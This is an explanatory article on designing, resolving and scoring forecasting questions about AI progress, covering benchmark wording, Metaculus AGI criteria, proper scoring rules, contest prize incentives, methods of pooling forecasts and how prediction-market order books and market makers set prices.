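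The word "annualised" can also mislead. It usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's revenue grows fivefold during a year at a steady rate, the annualised figure at the end is about twice the revenue for the whole year. Of the 33 forecasters who explained their revenue forecasts, nine explicitly used annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and the other 22 did not make clear which they meant.

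**A company's own risk rating** is more directly related to what governments worry about than a benchmark score is. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. A rise from medium to high for biological weapons meant, among other things, that a model could help people with basic training create a threat. But OpenAI assigns the ratings itself, and many of AI Digest's forecasters thought the company would have reason to underreport increases.

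Markets on AGI often rely on company announcements. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI* describes a Kalshi contract that requires a company to officially and explicitly announce that it has achieved AGI. "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. At one point, the price implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to making one in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Stating a personal belief doesn't appear to satisfy Kalshi's rules, so the contract's price depends on what executives choose to say as well as on what their systems can do.

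**Expert judgement** can cover work that no program can score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. But experts disagree. Timothy B. Lee points out that people in real workplaces may not agree on whether a task was done well, even after it is finished.

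### Common faults in questions

Some questions contain terms that people can read in different ways. A participant in a 2026 forecasting contest asked on Astral Codex Ten what would count as an "AI-created song". Longer definitions can be ambiguous too. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It* notes that if AGI is defined as "AI that can match humans at most tasks", people can still argue about which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

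Other questions have clear terms but don't cover every case. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article reports that the software is better at transcribing business meetings but worse at transcribing most other speech, the criteria don't settle the question.

An event can also meet a question's criteria without being what the writer had in mind. If the US government had taken over General Motors to save its car factories, that could have counted as nationalising an AI lab, because the company owned a self-driving car research division. Criteria can also exclude an event that some readers would count. One Manifold question was about when an AI system would reach 85% on an earlier version of the ARC benchmark. OpenAI's o3 passed 85%, but a trader pointed out that it had gone well over the question's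 cost limit. Someone mainly interested in reasoning ability would have considered the milestone reached.

Measures can change while a question is open. The organisers of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, changed most of its tasks in July 2025 and kept editing the instructions afterwards. About a tenth of the tasks also use live data from the web. A score from December 2025 is therefore hard to compare with the 24.5% that AI Digest's forecasters started from.

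A company can also stop using the measure that a question depends on. AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025, and the median forecast was 40%. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, so the question never got an answer. The underlying concern that AI might become dangerously good at changing people's minds was as relevant as before. A fallback rule could have helped, such as having independent experts apply OpenAI's old definition if the company dropped it.

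Some questions are easy to settle but depend mostly on something other than AI progress. "Hardware and supercomputing" was one of the four themes of the tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, and the TOP500 list of supercomputers is an obvious source for questions on that theme. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations with high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses lower precision. It also leaves out many large AI clusters because companies don't have to submit their machines. Knowing the purchasing plans of government laboratories helps in forecasting the top entry.

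The same problem affects neglected benchmarks. A forecaster predicting when AI will beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* has to guess whether any well-funded team will try, so the forecast is a poor measure of how hard the game is for AI.

### The wording of a benchmark question

Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest included a question about MATH, a dataset of difficult high-school mathematics problems. Forecasters had to predict the highest score that any eligible model would achieve by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The rules anticipated several possible arguments:

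- A model could write out its working before answering.
- Developers could train it in any way that didn't use the test problems.
- They didn't have to release the model, but they did have to report the score in a published paper or through an official company channel.
- Steinhardt would decide any ambiguous cases.

The rule on unreleased models let the best system in the world count even if it had not been released, and the rule on reporting helped prevent arguments among forecasters over rumours. Steinhardt later forecast the same question and admitted that it was a little improper to be both forecaster and judge, though most cases would probably be clear.

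A companion question used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In mid-2022, the official record was 67.5%, held by DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Google's Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects. Using the better model for each part of the exam would have given about 74.2%, but the rules required one model to achieve the whole score. The forecast therefore depended partly on whether a single organisation would combine two existing methods. Steinhardt put the probability of that at around 65%.

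### The Metaculus questions on general AI

Metaculus has two long-running questions on when general AI will arrive, and both require a single AI system to pass four tests. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is the easier of the two. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had reportedly passed three of that question's tests.

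| Test | Requirement for "weakly general" AI | Model that Mollick credited |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 |
| Language | Do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 |
| Mathematics | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | GPT-4 |
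| Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984, from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | None |

The three passes belong to three different models, whereas the question requires a single unified system. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but the SAT condition is hard to verify, because the web text that language models learn from may well include more than ten SAT exams, and developers rarely publish their training data.

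The video game has turned out to be the main obstacle, although *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) predicted that the conversation test would be the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which describes an attempt to get OpenAI's computer-using agent to play games, calls the question "resolved in spirit" and says *Montezuma's Revenge* is keeping it open. AI companies have little commercial reason to teach a language model an old Atari game under these conditions. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests it learns unfamiliar games efficiently, but those games are turn-based, and *Montezuma's Revenge* also requires fast, well-timed movements.

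In February 2021, the expected date for "weak AGI" was 2036, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). It later moved up to October 2025, the date given in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, where a trader bet on "no" because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. By the end of October 2025, it had slipped to October 2027. Blockchain.News reports Mollick's observation that forecasters then expected "weak AGI" later than they had before ChatGPT came out. AI became far more capable over those years, so the delay probably has more to do with the one remaining test than with slow progress.

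The harder question, on the first "general" AI system, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text. The system must also score at least 75% on every MMLU subject and 90% on average, and solve at least 90% of the programming problems in a dataset called APPS on the first attempt. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from written instructions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria.

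OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 88.7% on MMLU in 2024, just short of the required average. Many of the strongest models since then have no published scores on MMLU or APPS, so a model might already meet those criteria without anyone having shown it. Errors in the APPS dataset could also make 90% impossible even for a perfect programmer. If 90% is achievable, the hardest requirement is probably building the car with a robot. An AI system that can do all purely intellectual work could arrive well before one that can build the car.

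Both questions were still open in mid-2026, when Metaculus showed these medians:

| Question | October 2025 | Mid-2026 | Middle half of the mid-2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The forecast date for general AI moved forward by more than two and a half years, and part of that shift came after March 2026, when Longterm Wiki recorded a forecast of September 2032. The forecast date for weakly general AI, the easier milestone, moved by only six weeks. A reader who followed only the question about weakly general AI would have missed a large change in the forecasts for general AI.

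The criteria for general AI might also be too easy to meet in some respects. In the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, the author worries that a rigid system that can't develop new skills could still pass. The price implied a 76% chance that the system that passes won't deserve to be called AGI, but only a handful of people had traded, and the author will decide the answer.

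### Who settles the answer

The simplest way to settle a question is to name a source in advance, but this gives the source's owner a lot of influence over the result. *When prediction markets fail*, from the crypto arm of the venture-capital firm a16z, describes a market on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the government website named in the rules didn't show the change until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. In another market, about territory in Ukraine, someone allegedly edited the online map used to decide the outcome.

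The deadline in an AI question can be ambiguous when a test result comes out weeks after the model. For example, a model might be released in December and get its METR estimate in January. The criteria need to specify whether the deadline applies to the model's release, the test or the publication of the result.

On Manifold, the person who writes a question often settles it. This is quick and allows for common sense, but traders then have to predict how that person will decide. Referring vaguely to other judges doesn't solve this problem. The Manifold market on weak AGI required agreement among "industry experts", and one potential trader refused to bet, saying that such experts are biased and that the rules should have contained a definition instead.

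A resolution council is a more formal alternative. In 2019, a project called Parallel Forecast launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, made up of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would settle questions for any forecasting project. The council could judge what AI systems would be able to do if someone tried. For example, a forecaster in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 an AI system could learn to play Othello at a superhuman level only by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero methods would very probably have worked, but if nobody had applied them to Othello, the forecast would have been wrong on a strict reading. The council could instead decide whether it was at least 95% confident that the technology of 2020 was good enough.

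The same approach can protect a benchmark question. One of the project's questions was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a set of school mathematics problems by 2021. It could resolve "yes" if a network achieved that score, if experts judged that a capable lab could build a model that would, or if a model achieved an equally impressive result on another benchmark. Similar terms would have removed most of the problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*. The drawback is that forecasters have to trust the council, and its members have to reach confident conclusions about experiments that no one has run.

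Polymarket settles questions through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer, which stands unless someone else disputes it. In a dispute, people who own UMA's digital tokens can vote, and they may have bet on the outcome themselves. People bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. The BBC and other outlets described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit, and the market initially resolved "yes". Token holders disputed this, and the answer changed to "no".

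Polymarket also uses UMA for its contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, which traded at 12% in early June 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027* classifies the contract's rules as relying on multiple sources with no tiebreaker. If newspapers disagreed over whether remarks like Brockman's counted as an announcement, token holders might have to decide.

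a16z crypto suggests using language models as judges, because they could settle large numbers of questions and might be harder to manipulate. *hurtling through 2026* gives an informal example. Its author asked OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable to judge predictions about AI, including one about making a computer game from a one-paragraph prompt. Both thought it had probably come true and pointed to games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The author suspected that most of those games had involved more human work than the prediction allowed. An AI judge can be too trusting of advertising, and on questions about AI progress it may also have to assess its own developer's claims.

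If no fair answer is possible, the organiser can annul the question. In September 2021, Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), about a prize for chatbots that could pass for human, and resolved it as "Ambiguous" a month later. The last Loebner contest had taken place in 2019, so there may have been no one left to award the medal. Annulment spares forecasters an arbitrary result, but the buyer doesn't get the answer they paid for.

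### The dispute over Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In February 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published forecasts of whether AI would win a gold medal by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was based on their disagreement and would resolve "yes" if either acknowledged that an AI system had succeeded.

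Christiano and Yudkowsky had worded their forecasts slightly differently. Christiano's was about an AI system built before the contest it took part in. Yudkowsky's was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, and he deliberately ignored an existing AI challenge's rule that the system had to be open-source before the contest. The difference mattered in early 2025, when OpenAI's new reasoning models looked strong enough that someone might try them on the 2024 problems.

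A trader called AdamK argued that a gold-level score on the 2024 problems should count, as long as OpenAI could confirm that the model hadn't seen them. The original discussion had covered several years' contests, and such a score would show that the capability existed. Eric Neyman, who had bet 10,000 units of Manifold's play money on "no", replied that the system had to be built before the contest. Another trader explained that a model trained afterwards could have memorised the published solutions.

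Christiano then joined the discussion and said that only the 2025 contest could now count. This strict reading could only help the side with the lower forecast, which was Christiano's own. However, Christiano ruled before the contest, while both traders could still adjust their bets. AdamK had already said the decision belonged to Christiano and Yudkowsky.

In July, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Manifold didn't resolve the market until 9 December. Although the result was clear, one of two busy people had to acknowledge the achievement first.

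Christiano had also put the chance of an AI system solving the contest's hardest problem at 4%, and written a rule for identifying that problem, usually the sixth. As *hurtling through 2026* notes, none of the AI models solved problem six in 2025. So AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, although the two tests had seemed to measure much the same ability. Requiring the model to be publicly available can also change the date. Metaculus forecasters at one point expected a publicly available language model to win gold in July 2026, a year after Gemini's result.

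### Rewriting a question about automated AI research

"Will AI automate AI research by 2028?" has several possible meanings. The deadline could be the start or the end of 2028. "Automate" could mean that AI does all the work, does most of it, or merely could do it. "AI research" might include only programming and experiments, or also the choice of what to study. A first draft can remove these ambiguities by using time horizons:

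> By 31 December 2028, will METR estimate that any AI model has a 50% time horizon of at least 5,000 hours?

The threshold comes from the trend in November 2026. Seven more doublings at 3.6 months each would take the horizon from about one working week to 128 working weeks, or roughly 5,000 hours, by the end of 2028. A threshold of one working month would be too low, since the trend would reach it by mid-2027.

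This draft question has an exact answer in principle, but METR can hardly pay experts to spend two and a half years on each test task. Like the three-hour question, it also leaves out parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue.

METR has another measure that avoids very long tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure is closer to real research, but it has covered only this one project so far.

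The second draft measures the effect on research inside AI companies:

> By 31 December 2028, will METR publish an estimate that AI has made AI progress at any company at least ten times as fast as it would otherwise be?

Newsroom America describes a precedent for this, a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 that found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Under this draft, the question can't resolve "yes" just because a model does well on test tasks that have little to do with real research. But the draft doesn't measure automation itself. Progress could become ten times faster while people still choose every research direction, or AI could do all the research while progress speeds up much less because experiments have to wait for computer chips. The answer also depends on a company giving METR access and allowing it to publish the figure.

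The third draft no longer needs a particular publication:

> In January 2029, five named researchers with no financial ties to AI companies will vote on whether AI systems at the end of 2028 could have done, equally well, at least 90% of the work that research staff at leading AI companies did in 2026, including choosing what to study. The question resolves "yes" if at least three agree. Named substitutes will replace anyone who cannot vote, and the organiser will annul the question if there are still fewer than five votes.

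The panel can consider METR's estimates, company reports and anything else that has appeared by then, so the question can still be settled if one source disappears. This version also restores most of the original meaning. But forecasters have to predict the opinions of five people who may not know what is happening inside the companies, and "equally good results" is open to interpretation.

A buyer who can afford two questions could ask the second and the third. If forecasters thought a tenfold speed-up was likely but a "yes" from the panel was unlikely, they would expect AI research to become much faster while people still did an important part of it.

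## Scoring forecasters and combining their answers

Suppose two people forecast whether METR will publish an estimate of a tenfold speed-up in AI progress by the end of 2028. One gives 30% and the other 70%. Once the question resolves, the organiser needs a rule to turn each probability into a score.

One obvious scoring rule, awarding each forecaster the probability they gave to the outcome that happened, gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives a six 17% averages 0.72 points per roll, but one who gives it 5% averages 0.80.

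### Scores for yes/no questions

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score, a strictly proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If METR publishes the estimate, the 70% forecaster scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and the 30% forecaster scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If METR doesn't publish it, the two scores swap.

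To see why honesty pays, take a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r. The expected score is

> p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when r = p. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.30 from reporting 100% and 0.37 from reporting 30%.

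The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. A perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. If METR publishes the estimate, the two forecasters score ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20. This rule is also strictly proper, because the expected score, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is highest at r = p.

The log and Brier scores differ most near certainty. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. The same move worsens the Brier score by at most 0.018. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

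Good Judgment's open tournament site uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Metaculus says it wants to forecast unlikely events with serious consequences and considers log scores better for that. For questions about AI catastrophes, the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% forecast may matter a great deal, but it barely changes the Brier score. With the log score, however, one confident mistake can outweigh a long run of good forecasts.

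Proper scoring rules can also rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 70% and forecasts of 90% and 51%. The 51% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but the 90% forecast has the better expected score under the spherical rule, which is also proper.

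### Numeric forecasts and the forms that collect them

For a numeric question, such as the top score on a benchmark, the organiser can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

> CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here y is the actual result and F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less. The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the result was x or less, and 0 otherwise. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the statistics package scoringrules, explains that this is the Brier score for the question "will the result be above x?", added up over every possible x. Lower is better, and the score has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

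For example, one forecaster spreads probability evenly between 40% and 60% on a benchmark, while another spreads it evenly between 20% and 80%. Their CRPS depends on the result:

| Actual result | Forecast of 40–60% | Forecast of 20–80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 70% | 16.7 points | 11.7 points |

The narrow forecast scores better if it is right and worse if it is wrong. Unlike the CRPS, the log score for numeric questions uses only the probability density at the actual result. If the result were 61%, the narrow forecaster's CRPS would be only 7.7 points, but the log score would be minus infinity, the same as for a result of 95%. Metaculus also uses the log score for numeric questions, but it adds a small uniform density to every forecast to prevent such extreme scores.

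All of this assumes that forecasters can enter what they believe. In Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest, the forecasting site Hypermind capped the spread of the distributions forecasters could enter. In a comment on Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, a participant recalled that the cap had severely constrained some forecasts.

Suppose, for illustration, that a form accepts only bell curves with a standard deviation of at most 10 percentage points. A forecaster expects a score of about 15% on the MATH benchmark but sees a 10% chance of a breakthrough that takes it past 50%. The widest allowed curve centred on 15% gives a score above 50% a chance of only about 0.02%. To raise that chance to 10%, the forecaster would have to move the centre to about 37%, far above their best guess. A proper scoring rule can't fix this, because the form doesn't let the forecaster enter what they actually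 believe.

The published forecasts therefore looked more certain than some of the forecasters were. This matters for judging the contest, where the first year's MATH result fell far out in the tail of the combined forecast. But the cap can't fully explain that miss, since at least one experienced participant had not reached it on that question and was still badly wrong.

The participant who recalled the cap also suspected that the site's chart of current scores had led less informed forecasters to give lower forecasts. Survey methods have limits too, since fitting a smooth curve through three points, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, can hide a respondent's belief that a milestone will come either very soon or not for decades.

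### Comparing forecasters on different questions

A forecaster who knows an event's exact probability p still has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 95% chance. Two perfect forecasters could therefore have very different average scores just because they answered different questions. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists this among the weaknesses of comparing average Brier scores.

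Average scores on AI questions should also be read with caution. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasts had an average log score of 0.701 on the numeric questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned. A score of zero is no better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. The smaller series that top forecasters and AI safety experts answered in 2019–20 averaged 1.766, and all numeric questions on the site averaged 2.17. The 2019–20 group may have scored higher because they were better forecasters or because their questions were easier. Prieto suggests that the commissioned questions were harder or attracted less careful work.

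The question writer's choice of range also affects these scores. If the writer doubles the range and a forecaster's distribution stays the same, the forecast's log score relative to an even spread rises by about 0.69 in natural logarithms, although the forecaster knows nothing new.

Metaculus's peer score deals with question difficulty by comparing people who answered the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and each of the others'. For three forecasters who gave 5%, 20% and 60%, it works out as follows:

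| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −194 | +52 |
| 20% | +14 | +26 |
| 60% | +179 | −78 |

The scores in each column add up to zero. The peer score is still proper, since a forecaster can't change the others' log scores. However, it depends on the competition, so +20 against beginners is not equivalent to +20 against professionals.

Relative scores can also encourage people to skip questions that others know more about. Metaculus counteracts this in tournaments by adding up peer scores instead of averaging them, so a skipped question earns nothing. It also averages each score over the whole time the question was scheduled to be open, which rewards people for forecasting early.

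When a forecaster's score is averaged over a question's lifetime, the average has to cover the full period even if the question resolves early. A question on whether AI will reach some milestone before 2030 can resolve "yes" in 2027, but "no" only at the deadline. If scoring stopped at resolution, forecasters could do well by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore assigns a score of zero to the time between resolution and the deadline, so forecasters who were right can get surprisingly small scores.

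Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare bots with professionals using a similar head-to-head score. If its points have the same scale as the peer score, the bot team's −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to the actual outcome. The summer 2026 score of −0.26 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3%.

### How prizes distort forecasts

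A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. In a contest, they may care more about finishing first. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

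Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games run by the data-science site Kaggle, told the site that the winning method included modeling what competitors would submit and searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The top-five prizes in Metaculus's $50,000 AI tournament gave its entrants a similar incentive.

Asking a large number of questions doesn't always remove the problem, though many organisers assume it does. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, one contestant knows that each event has a 90% chance of going one way, while the others know nothing and answer 50%. With 32 or more questions, the informed contestant does better by reporting 70% than by honestly reporting 90%. A contestant who reports 90% beats the others only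 if more than 70% of the events go as expected, but one who reports 70% needs only more than 60%. Trailing contestants have the opposite incentive, to take long shots.

The temptation in this example is weak, because with 32 questions the honest contestant would already win more than 99.9% of the time. But the prize gives that contestant almost no reason to report 90% instead of 70%, and the buyer would much prefer the 90%. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts.

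The simplest solution is to pay each forecaster according to their own proper score. This is rare outside laboratories, partly because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer than many small payments. An organiser can also pay each forecaster the difference between their score and the average of the others' scores, which gives the same incentive to be honest as the peer score.

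If there has to be a single prize, Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest needs some randomness to make honesty always strictly best. Their lottery gives each of n forecasters a chance of winning equal to

> 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average of the others' scores)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by being honest and 49.4% by reporting 95%.

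The lottery encourages honest forecasts but does little to reward skill, since nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, or 2% with 100 contestants. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but AI questions often aren't independent.

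Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score. Forecasters with negative totals get nothing. Metaculus considers this method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions, and it gives less weight to closely related questions. Squaring still rewards some risk-taking, but forecasters no longer miss out on a prize just because they finish sixth. In the last quarter of 2024, the top bot in Metaculus's AI tournament won $9,658 and the fifth won $3,312.

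### Combining the answers

Most buyers want one number per question, and an organiser can combine forecasts in several ways. If three forecasters answer 5%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 28% and the median is 20%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the organiser divides each probability by the probability that the event won't happen, which gives odds of 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.27, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.27/1.27, or 21%.

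*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls the mean "linear pooling" and the geometric method "logarithmic pooling", because the geometric method averages the logarithms of the odds (log-odds). An organiser can also "extremize" the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100%, by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. The last row below uses 1.5.

| Method | 5%, 20%, 60% | 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 15%, 20%, 25% |
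|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 27% | 20% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 7% | 20% |
| Same, extremized | 12% | 2% | 11% |

When forecasters roughly agree, the first three methods give nearly the same answer. They differ most when someone gives a very low or very high probability. Changing one forecast from 5% to 0.1% hardly changes the mean but cuts the geometric mean of odds by two-thirds. That larger change improves the combined forecast if the forecaster has strong evidence, but is a serious error if they were careless. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the geometric result 0%, whatever the other forecasts were.

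The right way to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that a weighted mean is correct when each forecast describes a different possible situation, only one of which is real. For example, if a milestone has a 60% chance with continued growth in computing power and a 5% chance without it, the overall probability is the mean of the two, weighted by how likely each situation is.

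Suppose two forecasters each start from 50%, look at independent evidence and arrive at 80%. The correct combined probability is 94%, because the two sets of evidence reinforce each other. If they had both looked at the same evidence, the combined probability would still be 80%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean with an example in which two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, and the person asking has no idea which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. Tammet and colleagues would also use the mean if one expert were right and the other wrong. But experts on AI usually each have part of the relevant information, and then neither method is exactly right.

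That partial knowledge is also the main argument for extremizing. Someone with only part of the evidence should stay fairly close to the middle, so an average of such forecasts will be more cautious than the combined evidence justifies. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one type of average, that a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than hurt when forecasters have different information. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) formally justifies extremizing numeric estimates as well.

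Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments, but it doesn't seem to help in every case. On about 850 resolved yes/no Metaculus questions, multiplying the average log-odds by 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged and made the log score worse. Extremizing is probably less justified for forecasts of AI progress, since many of the forecasters have studied the same METR charts.

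On the same Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the Brier score of the mean from 0.138 to 0.122, while switching to the geometric mean of odds without weighting improved it only to 0.130. Weighting people by their past accuracy is also promising, but few forecasters have answered enough resolved AI questions for the weights to be reliable.

Metaculus's community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It would have come second in the 2024 bot tournament had it been eligible. Forecasters can easily get a decent score by copying it, so Metaculus often hides it for the first part of a tournament question. This keeps the early forecasts more independent, so the combined forecast contains more information.

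When forecasts are whole distributions, the result can depend heavily on how they are combined. Suppose one expert is nearly certain that a milestone will come around 2030 and another that it will come around 2050. Averaging their probabilities gives two peaks, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging their dates at each percentile instead gives one peak around 2040, a date that both experts consider very unlikely.

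How much the method matters also depends on how the buyer will use the combined forecast. Tammet and colleagues prove that the mean and the geometric mean of odds of two forecasts always fall on the same side of 50%, so choosing between them doesn't affect a decision with a 50% threshold. Buyers worried about AI risks often have much lower thresholds. Suppose a foundation would start a programme if the probability exceeded 25%, and it receives forecasts of 5%, 20% and 60%. It would go ahead if it used the mean (28%), but not if it used the median (20%) or the geometric mean of odds (21%). The foundation should choose the method before it sees the forecasts.

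## How prediction markets on AI work and where their prices mislead

Someone who uses a market price as a forecast doesn't have to choose between the mean and the median of individual forecasts. Traders weight their own views by how much money they risk, and the price stops moving when nobody wants to trade at it any more. How closely the price matches a probability depends on how the market brings traders together, how long it holds their money, and what some of them know.

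### Order books

Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges that match people betting "yes" with people betting "no", as Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) explains. Every "yes" contract has a matching "no" contract, and one of the two will pay $1. Suppose one trader offers 40 cents for a "yes" on METR publishing an estimate of a tenfold speed-up in AI progress, and another offers 60 cents for a "no". The exchange takes both payments, creates the pair and holds the dollar until the question resolves. Either trader can sell earlier at whatever price someone else will pay.

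Offers without a match wait in an order book. A thinly traded market might have these:

| Offer | Price of "yes" | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 47 cents | 500 |
| Sell | 43 cents | 100 |
| Buy | 37 cents | 100 |
| Buy | 30 cents | 400 |

The midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell is 40 cents, which a reader would take as a 40% chance. Someone who wants 300 "yes" contracts has to pay 43 cents each for the first 100 and 47 cents each for the rest, or $137. That order raises the latest price to 47 cents, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

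A small order can move the price even in a market with a large trading volume, because volume counts every past trade, while the effect of a new order depends on the offers waiting at that moment. Globes' *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, an interview with the Tel Aviv University psychologist Michael Gilead, mentions a Polymarket question about Israel's next prime minister with about $49 million in trades. Gilead thought a few thousand dollars could still influence its prices, and feared that political operatives would use such trades to fake momentum in the last days before the election. An AI company could do the same to look close to a breakthrough. Better-informed traders can profit by pushing a manipulated price back, but they have to notice it and have money available to trade.

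### Automated market makers

A sponsor who expects few traders can use a program that is always willing to trade. The best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson devised. The program keeps track of a cost function:

> C = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares sold so far, and b is a number that the sponsor chooses. Each share pays $1 if it wins. A trade costs the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of "yes" is

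> e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

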